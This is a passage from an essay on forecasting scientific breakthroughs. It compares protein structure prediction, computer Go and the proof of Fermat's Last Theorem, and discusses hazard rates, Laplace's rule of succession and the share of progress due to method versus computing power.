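AlQuraishi also had the advantage of writing in 2019. In 2012 the same method would have extended a nearly flat line and put the solution very far off, a worse forecast than Laplace's. The first clear sign, the rise in contact precision, came four years before the solution, and the jump in three-dimensional accuracy came two years before it. Contact precision didn't improve in 2020, perhaps because researchers had turned their attention to distances, so someone who followed only that measure would have seen progress stop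 in the year that AlphaFold 2 succeeded.

### A step that turned out to be unnecessary

Experts also seem to have misjudged what a solution would require. In 2008 the organisers added a refinement category, in which contestants try to improve an approximate structure. They assumed that methods based on data would fall short of atomic accuracy, which would require simulating the physical forces between atoms or something similar. After the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that the results suggested this assumption was "incorrect". Only four refinement methods improved the structures on average, and none brought a model close to the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 had reached directly. AlQuraishi also admitted having doubted that such accuracy was possible without physics-based methods.

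AlphaFold 2 used a physical energy function at the end to remove small clashes between atoms, but in most cases this hardly changed the structure.

Suppose that a forecaster in 2018 had estimated the chance of a breakthrough in predicting folds and multiplied it by the chance of a separate breakthrough in refinement. The answer would have been too low, because one network did both jobs. Davidson's forecast for a goal with three unmet requirements has the same vulnerability. The calculation is sound if all three are needed and independent, but people working on an unsolved problem may not know what it needs. (They can of course also leave something off the list, which makes a forecast too high.)

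### What "solved" covered

The organisers called the problem solved for individual protein chains that settle into a definite shape. Some scientists objected to the word "solved" even with that limit.

One objection was that AlphaFold 2 relies on the sequences of related proteins, which a protein doesn't use when it folds. The organisers replied that accuracy on the hardest targets in 2020 didn't fall when few related sequences were available. In a larger sample, though, DeepMind found that accuracy still depended on the number of related sequences when there were fewer than about 30. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) finds a similar dependence in general-purpose AI coding agents, which predict structures reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures and much worse without it.

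Another objection was that AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final structure but not how the chain folds into it. AlQuraishi considers the folding process a different problem, which might take 5 years or 100 to solve. This seems right, so protein folding in the literal sense is still unsolved.

AlQuraishi also expected most of what remained unsolved in static structure, including complexes of several proteins, to be engineering problems. These might take a lot of work, but experts would know what to do. The later rounds of CASP allow a partial check on this prediction.

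### The same methods on neighbouring problems

In 2022, methods based on AlphaFold greatly improved the prediction of protein complexes. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the gains were smaller in the 2024 round, and that some of them may have been due to easier targets. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the complexes were still very difficult, and that each group got only about a quarter of those right. Its assessors call the prediction of complexes an unsolved challenge.

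Predictions for single proteins, by contrast, have remained accurate. In 2024 at least one contestant got the fold right for every target, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* describes fold prediction for single domains (the compact units that make up a protein) as nearly solved. Scores have barely risen since 2022, probably because most predictions already agree with experiment as well as the measurements allow. Large proteins are the main exception. Of the 21 targets whose best score was below 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

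The other results from 2024 were worse:

- **Antibodies bound to their targets** were among the hardest complexes. The best group combined AlphaFold with an older, physics-based method and still did poorly on three of eight targets.
- **RNA**, a chain molecule related to DNA, defeated nearly every method when there was no similar structure to copy. Deep learning did no better than traditional approaches. Miao (2026), in a talk on a separate series of RNA tests, lists the overall fold among the things that recent programs still get wrong.
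- **Molecules that change shape** were also difficult. Assessors counted five partial successes among ten targets with several distinct shapes, and only one of those included an accurate prediction of a shape that nobody had seen before.
- **Small molecules bound to proteins**, which matter for drug design, gave mixed results. AlphaFold 3, a later version, placed about half of them accurately enough to be useful to a chemist, but no method was good at predicting how tightly they bind.

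The way the method works explains much of this pattern. AlphaFold 2 needed many known structures to learn from, and it got much of its information from mutations that had occurred together during evolution. Proteins that have worked together for millions of years carry such paired mutations where they touch. An antibody and its target usually don't, because an animal develops its antibodies during its own lifetime. RNA is probably hard to predict because too few structures are known. The public archive released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues acknowledge that RNA may also be harder in itself.

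A forecaster in 2020 could have used these facts to judge which related problems would be solved next. Resemblance to protein folding was a weaker guide, since it would have wrongly suggested that RNA folding would be next.

CASP (2026) described the 2024 results as a possible "performance plateau" and chose categories for the 2026 round in which deep learning had not yet done well. The organisers also asked laboratories for structures that AlphaFold 3 predicts poorly, so average scores from 2026 won't be directly comparable with earlier ones. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines side by side and selects the best of their structures. A ranking doesn't show how close the predictions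 came to the measured structures, so first place in immune complexes could reflect either a breakthrough or another year of small gains.

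## Computer Go: evidence from playing strength

Go has no contest like CASP, but playing strength is easy to measure because programs can play rated games against people and each other. The ratings reflect two changes of method about ten years apart. The second took programs from amateur to superhuman level in under two years. It also came with far more computing power and a bigger team than any earlier Go program had, which makes it harder to judge how sudden the advance was.

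In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and score by surrounding territory and capturing stones. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first program to 1968, when Albert Zobrist wrote one for a thesis. By 1987 at the latest, programs were better than human beginners. They took at least 30 more years to overtake the best professionals.

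### Why the chess method failed

A chess program lists its legal moves, the replies to each, and the replies to those, as far ahead as time allows. It scores the position at the end of each sequence, then works backwards to find the move that leads to the best score against good replies.

Go has too many possible moves for a program to look far ahead by checking every sequence. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per turn in chess and 250 in Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore means checking about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

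Scoring positions was the bigger problem. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a useful estimate of who is ahead. In Go all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may not be clear until many moves later. *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2014) explains that human players judge this using tactical skill and a sense of the whole board, which programmers found very hard to write down as rules.

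### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, described Monte Carlo tree search, a method that needs no rules for scoring unfinished games. It judges a position by playing random games, called playouts, from that position to the end and counting how many each side wins. The program needs only the rules of Go, which determine who has won a finished game.

Suppose that a program has to choose between moves A and B:

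1. It tries each move, then plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends. After many playouts, it has won 73% of those that began with A and 54% of those that began with B.
2. It spends most of its remaining playouts on A, but keeps trying B occasionally in case the early results were misleading.
3. It adds the opponent's replies to A to its tree and keeps a separate count for each. If one reply is strong, more of the playouts go through that reply and A's percentage falls.
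4. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most wins. IEEE Spectrum explains why it doesn't choose the highest percentage: 65,000 wins in 100,000 playouts are a safer guide than 7 wins in 10.

Programs improved quickly. In 2009 one called Fuego beat a top professional, Chou Chun-hsun, without a handicap on a small board of 9 by 9 lines. On the full board, *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) records that the program Zen rose from 1 dan to 5 dan on the online server KGS between 2009 and early 2012. (Dan are the ranks of strong amateurs, and professionals have a separate scale above them.)

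A bet described in the same post shows how fast programs improved. In 1997 John Tromp, an amateur of about 1 dan, bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the bet in 2010 by beating a program 4–0, but in January 2012 he lost 3–1 to Zen.

Then progress slowed. By 2015 Zen and Crazy Stone had reached no higher than 6 dan on KGS, still an amateur rank. A forecaster who restarted Laplace's rule in 2006, when the new method arrived, would have given an 83% chance of success within five years, but no program succeeded in that time.

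### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two convolutional neural networks, which treat the board as an image. The policy network proposes moves, so the search can ignore most of the 250 or so legal ones. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search depends less on random games.

DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from KGS. It predicted 57% of moves correctly, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. A copy then improved by playing against previous versions of itself.

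The value network was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so a network trained on whole games memorised the outcomes. DeepMind avoided this by having the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and taking only one position from each.

To choose a move, AlphaGo works as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, say 40% for A and 10% for B.
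2. The program runs many simulations. Each one follows the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus proportional to **P/(1+N)**, where P is the move's probability and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A's bonus starts at four times B's, but after three visits to A the two are equal.
3. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates it twice. The value network might give +0.6, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A quick playout might end in a loss, which counts as −1. The program takes the average, −0.2.
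4. It uses this number to update the average of every move on the path to the position. At the end, it plays the move it has visited most.

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It beat Crazy Stone in 77% of games even when that program started with four extra stones. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap.

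Fan Hui won two of five informal games against AlphaGo, played at a faster pace. CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre, put him at around 600th to 700th in the world and reported that DeepMind accepted that this version of AlphaGo would have lost to Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players. An improved version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and a still stronger one beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in May 2017.

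### Learning without human games

Later in 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program uses one network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions, without playouts.

The search lets the network improve. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 20%, but after 1,600 simulations the search has spent 60% of its visits on that move. The search's figure is usually better because the search has looked ahead. Training moves the network's probability towards 60% and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result of the game. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

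After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Programs of this kind are far stronger than people in normal games, although people later found unusual ways to beat some of them.

### Method or computing power

Shortly before the Lee Sedol match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that AlphaGo's advance was less sudden than it looked. AlphaGo had much more hardware than its rivals, and Brundage thought a fair comparison should allow for this and for its data and the size of its team.

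DeepMind's tests make part of this adjustment possible. They measure playing strength on the Elo scale. A 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games and is worth roughly one amateur rank. CPUs are ordinary processors, and GPUs are graphics processors, which run neural networks much faster.

| Program | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 |
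| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, as it played Fan Hui | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 3,168 |

With one GPU, AlphaGo was only 252 Elo points ahead of Crazy Stone, and Brundage calls it slightly stronger. But a second GPU added 557 points, more than the other 278 GPUs and all the extra CPUs combined. One GPU was probably too slow to run both networks for the whole search, and a second costs little, so the one-GPU version seems too weak for a fair comparison.

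The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui was rated 1,211 Elo points above Crazy Stone. Hardware accounts for 79% of that lead if everything beyond the first GPU counts as extra hardware, but 21% if only the move from one machine to many counts. The version with two GPUs already had two thirds of the lead, so most of the lead seems to have come from the method.

A test on a single machine supports this. With both networks switched off, AlphaGo's rating fell to 1,457, well below Crazy Stone's. The policy network alone raised it to 2,416, and adding the value network brought it to 2,890. The field's usual return on computing power also seems too low to explain the lead. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that ten times as much computing power went with a gain of about 246 points in Go. At that rate, a gain of 1,211 points would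 take about 80,000 times as much. (This is only a rough check, since the two studies calculated ratings differently.)

AlphaGo Zero is further evidence that method matters. It won all 100 of its games using four of Google's specialised neural-network chips, while its opponent used 48. When DeepMind compared network designs on the same training data, two design changes each raised the program's rating by about 600 points.

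However, much of the computing had moved from playing to training. The strongest version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself over 40 days. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) cites an OpenAI estimate that AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of 2012. The method needed hardware that earlier researchers didn't have. Brundage doubted that the same algorithms could have produced a superhuman player 10 or 20 years earlier.

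We can't estimate the effect of people and money in the same way, because nobody built AlphaGo with a small team for comparison. Brundage counted 15 to 20 people at DeepMind, compared with one or two on Facebook's Go program. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported sum of more than $500 million, according to a chronology from the University of Alberta. Brundage also writes that game AI experts who met about a year before the match generally agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress. More people and money probably brought the result forward, but we can only guess by how much.

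### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

DeepMind's 2016 paper described victory over a professional as a feat that people had thought "at least a decade away". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, took this to mean that AlphaGo had beaten the trend by at least ten years. In his view, this disproved the idea that AI always improves smoothly and that new algorithms never cause jumps. He later admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

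The support for "a decade" is weaker than it sounds. Silver and colleagues cite three works for it, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. Anyone who said in 2002 that the goal was at least a decade away was right. The 2014 work is a *Wired* article in which Coulom forecast about ten years, which was too long.

Other forecasts of when computers would master Go varied widely. Thompson and colleagues recall that in 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years. The chess master David Levy, whose public predictions about computer chess had mostly been right, writes in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that he expected computers to reach world champion level in about 2035. Jonathan Schaeffer, one of the scientists who wrote for IEEE Spectrum, once thought it wouldn't happen in his lifetime, but by 2014 he thought it could plausibly happen soon. In early 2015 the games researcher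 Michael Bowling told Brundage it would take five years at most.

The programmer Hiroshi Yamashita made the most accurate forecast that Brundage found. In 2011 he extrapolated the improvement in Go programs and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in four years. His forecast was one year early if the Lee Sedol match marks the crossover, and two years early if the Ke Jie match does.

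Yamashita and Coulom were looking at different parts of the curve, which may explain much of their disagreement. The table shows how long programs would have needed, at various rates of progress, to gain the 1,211 points that separated AlphaGo from Crazy Stone. It counts one amateur rank as 230 points.

| Rate of progress | Elo points per year | Years to gain 1,211 points |
|---|---|---|
| Zen, 2009 to early 2012 | about 300 | 4 |
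| Zen, early 2012 to late 2015 | about 60 | 20 |
| Go programs since the 1970s (Thompson and colleagues) | 84 | 14 |

These figures are rough, because whole ranks are a coarse measure and the long-run average includes AlphaGo. But they show why one person could see a break of ten years or more and another could see hardly any. Yamashita's success was also partly luck, because the trend he had extended soon flattened and a method that wasn't part of it made up the shortfall.

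Earlier results had suggested that the new method would do this. In December 2014 a team that included several of AlphaGo's developers published a network that chose moves without looking ahead. It won 11% of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. A group in Edinburgh had independently trained a similar network. Less than a year later, AlphaGo's improved policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, also without looking ahead.

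DeepMind's rivals were also adding neural networks to their programs. Brundage reports that Facebook's program gained two or three ranks in a few months and reached 5 dan, and that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. He considers DeepMind's lead less impressive in light of this progress. That several teams improved quickly after adopting neural networks also strengthens the case that the method had raised the hazard rate.

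A forecast based only on elapsed time would have left out this evidence. At the end of 2014, 46 years after Zobrist's program, Laplace's rule gave about a 4% chance that a program would beat a top professional within two years. Counting from 2006 instead raised this to 18%. The published networks justified a higher estimate than either, but probably not near-certainty, because nobody had yet shown how much they would improve a full search.

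### The smoother record in chess

Chess programs had reached the bottom of the human range by 1957, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That progress took about 40 years, roughly as long as in Go, but it was steadier. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the ratings of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump as large as ten years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress and was partly due to new hardware.

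The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference. The Swedish list tests programs on standard hardware, so it leaves out special machines like Deep Blue, while AlphaGo's most famous results came from a special system. But even on one machine with eight GPUs, AlphaGo was 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone, which equals more than 11 years of progress at the long-run rate for Go.

In chess, computing power was a good predictor of progress. Thompson and colleagues found that it accounted for 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs, but only 49% in Go. Deep Blue's designers planned their machine assuming that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points, close to the 242 that Thompson and colleagues later measured.

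Better algorithms mattered in chess as well. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer from 1994. But those improvements arrived in many small steps over more than 20 years, so a forecaster who extrapolated the trend would have included their effect without knowing what they were.

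## Fermat's Last Theorem: evidence from the history of proofs

Unlike protein structure prediction and Go, a conjecture has no score that people can follow from year to year, so a forecaster has to look for other signs that its hazard rate has risen. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a clear sign came in 1986, eight years before Wiles completed the proof, but most experts seem to have drawn little hope from it.

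### What three centuries of attempts achieved

The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. When n is 2, there are infinitely many, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Around 1637, Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that he had a marvellous proof, which the margin was too small to hold. Nobody has found this proof. In the NOVA documentary *The Proof* (1997), Wiles says that Fermat couldn't have had the modern proof, which depends on twentieth-century mathematics.

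It is enough to prove the theorem for n = 4 and for every odd prime, because every n above 2 is divisible by at least one of these. For instance, a solution for n = 6 would give one for n = 3, since every sixth power is also a cube.

Fermat proved the case n = 4. He showed that any solution would lead to a smaller one, and so on forever, which is impossible with positive whole numbers. Leonhard Euler gave a proof for n = 3 in the eighteenth century, though it had a gap that others later filled. Dirichlet and Legendre proved n = 5 in 1825, and Gabriel Lamé proved n = 7 in 1839. Each of these arguments worked for only one exponent, and there are infinitely many primes, so nobody could finish the problem this way.

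In 1850 Ernst Kummer proved the theorem for a whole class of primes at once. Complex numbers let one split aᵖ + bᵖ into p factors. If these have nothing in common and their product is the p-th power cᵖ, one would like to conclude that each factor is itself a p-th power (apart from some harmless extra terms), which leads to a contradiction. This step is valid for ordinary whole numbers because each is a product of primes in only one way. In the larger number system that Kummer needed, a number may have several factorisations. He found a test for the primes p for which the argument still works, and mathematicians now call these primes regular. Of the odd primes below 100, only 37, 59 and 67 fail the test.

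But nobody could prove that there were infinitely many regular primes, and a 1915 proof showed that infinitely many primes are irregular. Mathematicians found further tests that worked for irregular primes one at a time, and later applied them in bulk by computer. According to Rubin and Silverberg's *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures*, computers had verified the theorem up to exponent 125,000 by 1978 and four million by 1993. A graph of this progress would have looked impressive but been useless for forecasting a proof, because infinitely many exponents remained after each advance.

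The most striking advance before 1986 came in 1983, when Gerd Faltings proved Louis Mordell's 1922 conjecture that every equation in a large class has only finitely many solutions in fractions. Dividing Fermat's equation, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, by cⁿ gives xⁿ + yⁿ = 1, where x and y are fractions. This equation is in Mordell's class whenever n is at least 4, so Fermat's equation could have only finitely many solutions for each such exponent, not counting multiples of the same solution. But the proof gave no limit on their size, so a computer search couldn't rule them out.

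In 1985 Andrew Granville and Roger Heath-Brown independently used Faltings's result to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for "almost all" exponents, meaning that the share of exponents for which it might fail shrinks towards zero as the range grows. The theorem could still have failed for every prime exponent that nobody had checked, because the share of whole numbers that are prime also shrinks towards zero.

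Wiles had been trying to prove the theorem since he was ten, but he put it aside when he became a research student in the 1970s. He told NOVA that the only techniques available were about 130 years old and didn't seem to get to the root of the problem, and he calls them "tired" in an autobiographical note for the Shaw Prize.

### How a solution would produce an impossible curve

The new method came from the study of elliptic curves. An **elliptic curve** is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = f(x), where f is a cubic polynomial with three different roots. For Fermat's problem, the coefficients are rational numbers. (Despite the name, the curve is not an ellipse.)

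The link to Fermat depends on counting a curve's solutions when only remainders matter. Ribet, in *Galois representations and modular forms*, uses the example y² + y = x³ − x², which becomes an equation of the standard form after a change of variables. Choose a prime q and look for pairs x and y, each from 0 to q−1, for which the two sides leave the same remainder on division by q. There are usually about q such pairs, so mathematicians record the shortfall, which is q minus the actual number:

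| Prime q | Solutions | Shortfall | Coefficient of X^q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | −2 | −2 |

The last column comes from a calculation that doesn't involve the curve. Multiplying X by (1 − Xᵐ)²(1 − X¹¹ᵐ)² for every m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and expanding, gives a series that begins X − 2X² − X³ + 2X⁴ + X⁵ + 2X⁶ − 2X⁷. Its coefficients match the shortfalls for every prime except possibly 11, which mathematicians call a bad prime because two of the curve's roots leave the same remainder there.

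This product is an example of a modular form, a function of a complex variable with an extraordinary amount of symmetry. If X = e^(2πiz), the function satisfies

**f((rz+s)/(tz+u)) = (tz+u)²·f(z)**

for all whole numbers r, s, t and u such that ru − st = 1 and t is a multiple of 11. The number 11 is called the level of the form. An elliptic curve is **modular** if there is a modular form of this type, at some level, whose coefficients match the curve's shortfalls for all but finitely many primes.

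In 1955 Yutaka Taniyama suggested that all elliptic curves might be modular, and in the early 1960s Goro Shimura stated the conjecture in its present form, that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. Wiles (1995) writes in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* that this modularity conjecture became widely known only in 1967, when André Weil included it in a paper as an exercise for the reader.

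In 1985 Gerhard Frey connected the conjecture to Fermat's equation. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. Frey used the supposed solution to write down an elliptic curve:

**y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)**

The roots are 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ, so the gaps between them are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ, which equals cᵖ. All three gaps are perfect p-th powers. This is so unusual that Frey suspected the curve could not be modular.

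Jean-Pierre Serre worked out what one would have to prove to confirm this, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in the summer of 1986. A prime is bad for Frey's curve if it divides one of the gaps, so the bad primes are those that divide a, b or c. If the curve were modular, the level of its modular form would be the product of these primes. But because the gaps are p-th powers, the odd bad primes seem to disappear if one looks only at remainders on division by p. Ribet showed that one could then remove the odd primes from the level and find a form of level 2 with the same remainders. The lowest level with a suitable form is 11, so no such form exists and Frey's curve can't be modular.

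So any solution to Fermat's equation would produce an elliptic curve that isn't modular. If all elliptic curves are modular, there is no solution.

None of the ingredients was new in 1985. Yves Hellegouarch had studied curves like Frey's since the late 1960s, though without connecting them to modular forms. The modularity conjecture was even older. It took more than 15 years for somebody to put the two together.

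### The proof, the gap and the repair

Wiles started work on the modularity conjecture as soon as he heard of Ribet's result. He needed to prove it only for semistable curves, because Frey's curve is semistable. A curve is semistable if at most two of its three roots leave the same remainder at any bad prime.

1. **Start with remainders on division by 3.** A theorem by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell implies that, for most curves, some modular form has coefficients that leave the same remainders as the curve's shortfalls.
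2. **Extend the match to 9, 27, 81 and so on.** Two whole numbers that leave the same remainder on division by every power of 3 must be equal, so a match for all of these powers would show that the curve is modular.
3. **Compare two collections.** Mathematicians encode a curve's remainders in objects called Galois representations. Wiles considered all the representations that extend the starting one and meet certain conditions, as the curve's own representation does. Some of these come from modular forms. If he could show that they all do, the curve would have to be modular.
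4. **Show that the collections are the same size.** In the spring of 1991, Wiles found that he could do this by comparing two numbers, one calculated from each collection. He then needed an upper bound on the first number.
5. **Deal with the exceptions.** For some curves the first step fails. In May 1993 Wiles found that he could use 5 instead of 3 for these. He replaced the awkward curve with another that has the same remainders on division by 5 and for which the first step works. Once he knew that the second curve was modular, he could use its modular form as the starting point for the first.

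Wiles thought he had obtained the upper bound in the fourth step by extending Matthias Flach's recent method. He announced the proof in Cambridge on 23 June 1993. That summer his colleague Nick Katz checked the manuscript line by line and asked a question about this step that Wiles couldn't answer. In December Wiles announced that the calculation of the upper bound was incomplete. Rubin and Silverberg report that he expected to finish it soon using the ideas from his lectures.

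He couldn't. In January 1994 his former student Richard Taylor joined him, and they spent months trying to repair the argument. On 19 September, while trying to work out why Flach's method failed, Wiles realised that an approach he had abandoned in 1991 would work. Faltings (1995) writes in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* that the paper Wiles wrote with Taylor "does not close this gap but circumvents it". Wiles's December forecast was therefore right about the outcome, wrong about the method, and probably too optimistic about the time.

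Even with the gap, the lectures were strong evidence that the modularity conjecture had become easier to attack. Before Wiles, mathematicians had proved it for only finitely many essentially different curves. He used his methods to prove it for infinitely many, without relying on the faulty step. In *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced*, Darmon (2007) reports that four mathematicians, including Taylor, announced a proof for all curves six years after the lectures. The two-stage model would predict this if the hazard rate is high once a suitable method exists.

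The proof's correctness is no longer in serious doubt. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a complete version that an AI model wrote in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard compiled and checked it, and writes in the Xena blog post *FLT* (2026) that it adds essentially nothing to the mathematics. The new argument covers only prime exponents of 17 or more, so the Lean version uses an earlier Lean proof of Kummer's theorem for the smaller ones.

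### What a forecaster could have expected in 1986

By 1986 the theorem had been open for 349 years. Laplace's rule gives 9/359, or 2.5%, for a proof in the next nine years, which takes us to the publication of Wiles's paper in 1995. Other starting dates give very different answers:

| Start of the clock | Years of failure by 1986 | Laplace's rule, next 9 years | Semi-informative prior with f = 1/50, next 9 years |
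|---|---|---|---|
| 1637: Fermat's note | 349 | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 1955: Taniyama's question | 31 | 22% | 10% |
| 1967: the modularity conjecture becomes widely known | 19 | 31% | 12% |
| 1986: Ribet's theorem | 0 | 90% | 16% |

The 90% is far too high. Ribet's theorem replaced one unsolved problem with another, and nobody knew how to solve the second one either.

Ribet's theorem made it hard to defend the 2.5% chance that Laplace's rule gives for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It showed that any proof of the modularity conjecture would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had to be at least as likely as a proof of the conjecture. But Laplace's rule gives the conjecture 22%, counting from 1955. The two forecasts were compatible before 1986, but afterwards a forecaster had to raise the first or lower the second.

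It seems more reasonable to raise the first forecast than to lower the second. The argument for lowering the second is that the modularity conjecture must be very hard if it implies a theorem no one could prove for 349 years. However, the people who failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem had mostly used other methods, and the modularity conjecture didn't exist for the first three centuries. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about how long specialists in elliptic curves would take to prove it. The first forecast should not necessarily rise to 22%, because that figure depends on Laplace's generous first-trial probability. With f at 1/50, the forecast would be about 10%.

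Most experts seem to have been more pessimistic. John Coates, who had supervised Wiles's doctorate, told NOVA that he hadn't expected to see a proof of the modularity conjecture in his lifetime. Ribet said he was among the "vast majority" who thought the conjecture completely inaccessible, and that he hadn't even thought about trying to prove it. Both were speaking after Wiles's proof, when their earlier pessimism made his achievement more impressive. Neither gave a probability, so we can't tell whether they would have put the chance at 1% or 10%.

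The experts had good reasons for pessimism. Shimura had proved the conjecture for a special family of curves in 1971, but Ribet explains that no semistable curve belongs to this family, so the result couldn't help with Fermat. Wiles told NOVA that for the first several years he didn't think anyone had "any real idea how to do it". The experts seem to have been right that no adequate method existed in 1986, but wrong about how soon one would appear. Many mathematicians also considered the Riemann hypothesis out of reach in 1986, and in that case their pessimism was justified, since the problem stayed open for another 40 years.

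A forecast of about 10% would have been four times the one based on the age of Fermat's problem, but the proof would still have come as a surprise. The strongest signs appeared later, but Wiles worked in secret and didn't confide in a colleague until January 1993. By 1991 he could prove the conjecture for infinitely many essentially different curves. If he had published this, other specialists would have known that the hazard rate had risen. At the end of 1992, a forecaster counting from 1955 with f at 1/50 would have treated the six years since Ribet's theorem as six more years of failure, and would have given only a 3% chance of a proof in the next three years.

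CASP made this kind of secrecy harder because any team that wanted credit had to enter the contest. Mathematicians often have good reasons to hide partial progress. Wiles wanted to avoid distraction, and a rival could have used his partial results to finish first.

### Which changes of method are visible in advance

The table compares Fermat's Last Theorem with three other well-known problems, whose proofs came with different amounts of warning. It also shows the forecast that Laplace's rule would have given ten years before each proof.

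| Problem | Posed | Proved | Laplace's rule, 10 years before the proof | An early public sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1852 | 1976 | 8% | Computer tests of parts of the proof, about 10 years before |
| Poincaré conjecture | 1904 | 2003 | 10% | Hamilton's programme, about 20 years before |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1637 | 1994 | 3% | Ribet's theorem, 8 years before |
| Sensitivity conjecture | 1992 | 2019 | 36% | A simpler equivalent problem, 27 years before |

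The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it 11 years later. Mathematicians then needed another 86 years to produce a correct proof, whereas the gap in Wiles's proof took about a year to fix. A nearly complete proof therefore does not always mean that a complete one is close.

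Kempe's basic idea was sound, though. The first step is to list small groups of regions, at least one of which must appear in every map. The second is to show that any map containing a group on the list can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. There is then no smallest map that needs five colours, and so no map that needs five.

Heinrich Heesch thought a suitable list might contain around 10,000 groups of regions, and in the 1960s he and Karl Dürre began testing candidates by computer. Each extra region in the ring around a group roughly triples the number of colourings to check, so the largest groups were far too large for the computers of the time. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found a list of fewer than 2,000 groups with rings small enough to check, and in 1976 they completed the proof of the four colour theorem using more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

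By about 1970, specialists knew what sort of calculation could solve the problem and roughly how large it would be. A forecaster could have compared that size with the growth of computing power. The main uncertainty was whether a list with small enough rings existed.

The Poincaré conjecture is that any finite three-dimensional space with no edge is a three-dimensional sphere, up to stretching and bending, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced a way to deform a space gradually so that its curvature evens out, as heat does when it spreads through a metal bar. He showed that spaces whose curvature is positive in a certain sense become round. In other cases the process can pinch off a thin neck, creating a singularity where the curvature becomes infinite. Hamilton planned to cut the space at such necks and continue, but he couldn't rule out some other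 kinds of singularity that would have made this impossible. Grigori Perelman ruled them out in papers posted in 2002 and 2003, using quantities that can only increase as the space changes.

Hamilton's programme was about as good a leading indicator as pure mathematics offers. There was a method and a proof of an important special case, and specialists could say what was blocking the rest. The programme was a good guide to how the problem would be solved, but not to when. A forecaster who restarted the count for Laplace's rule of succession in 1982 would have been too confident, giving a 91% chance of a proof by 1992.

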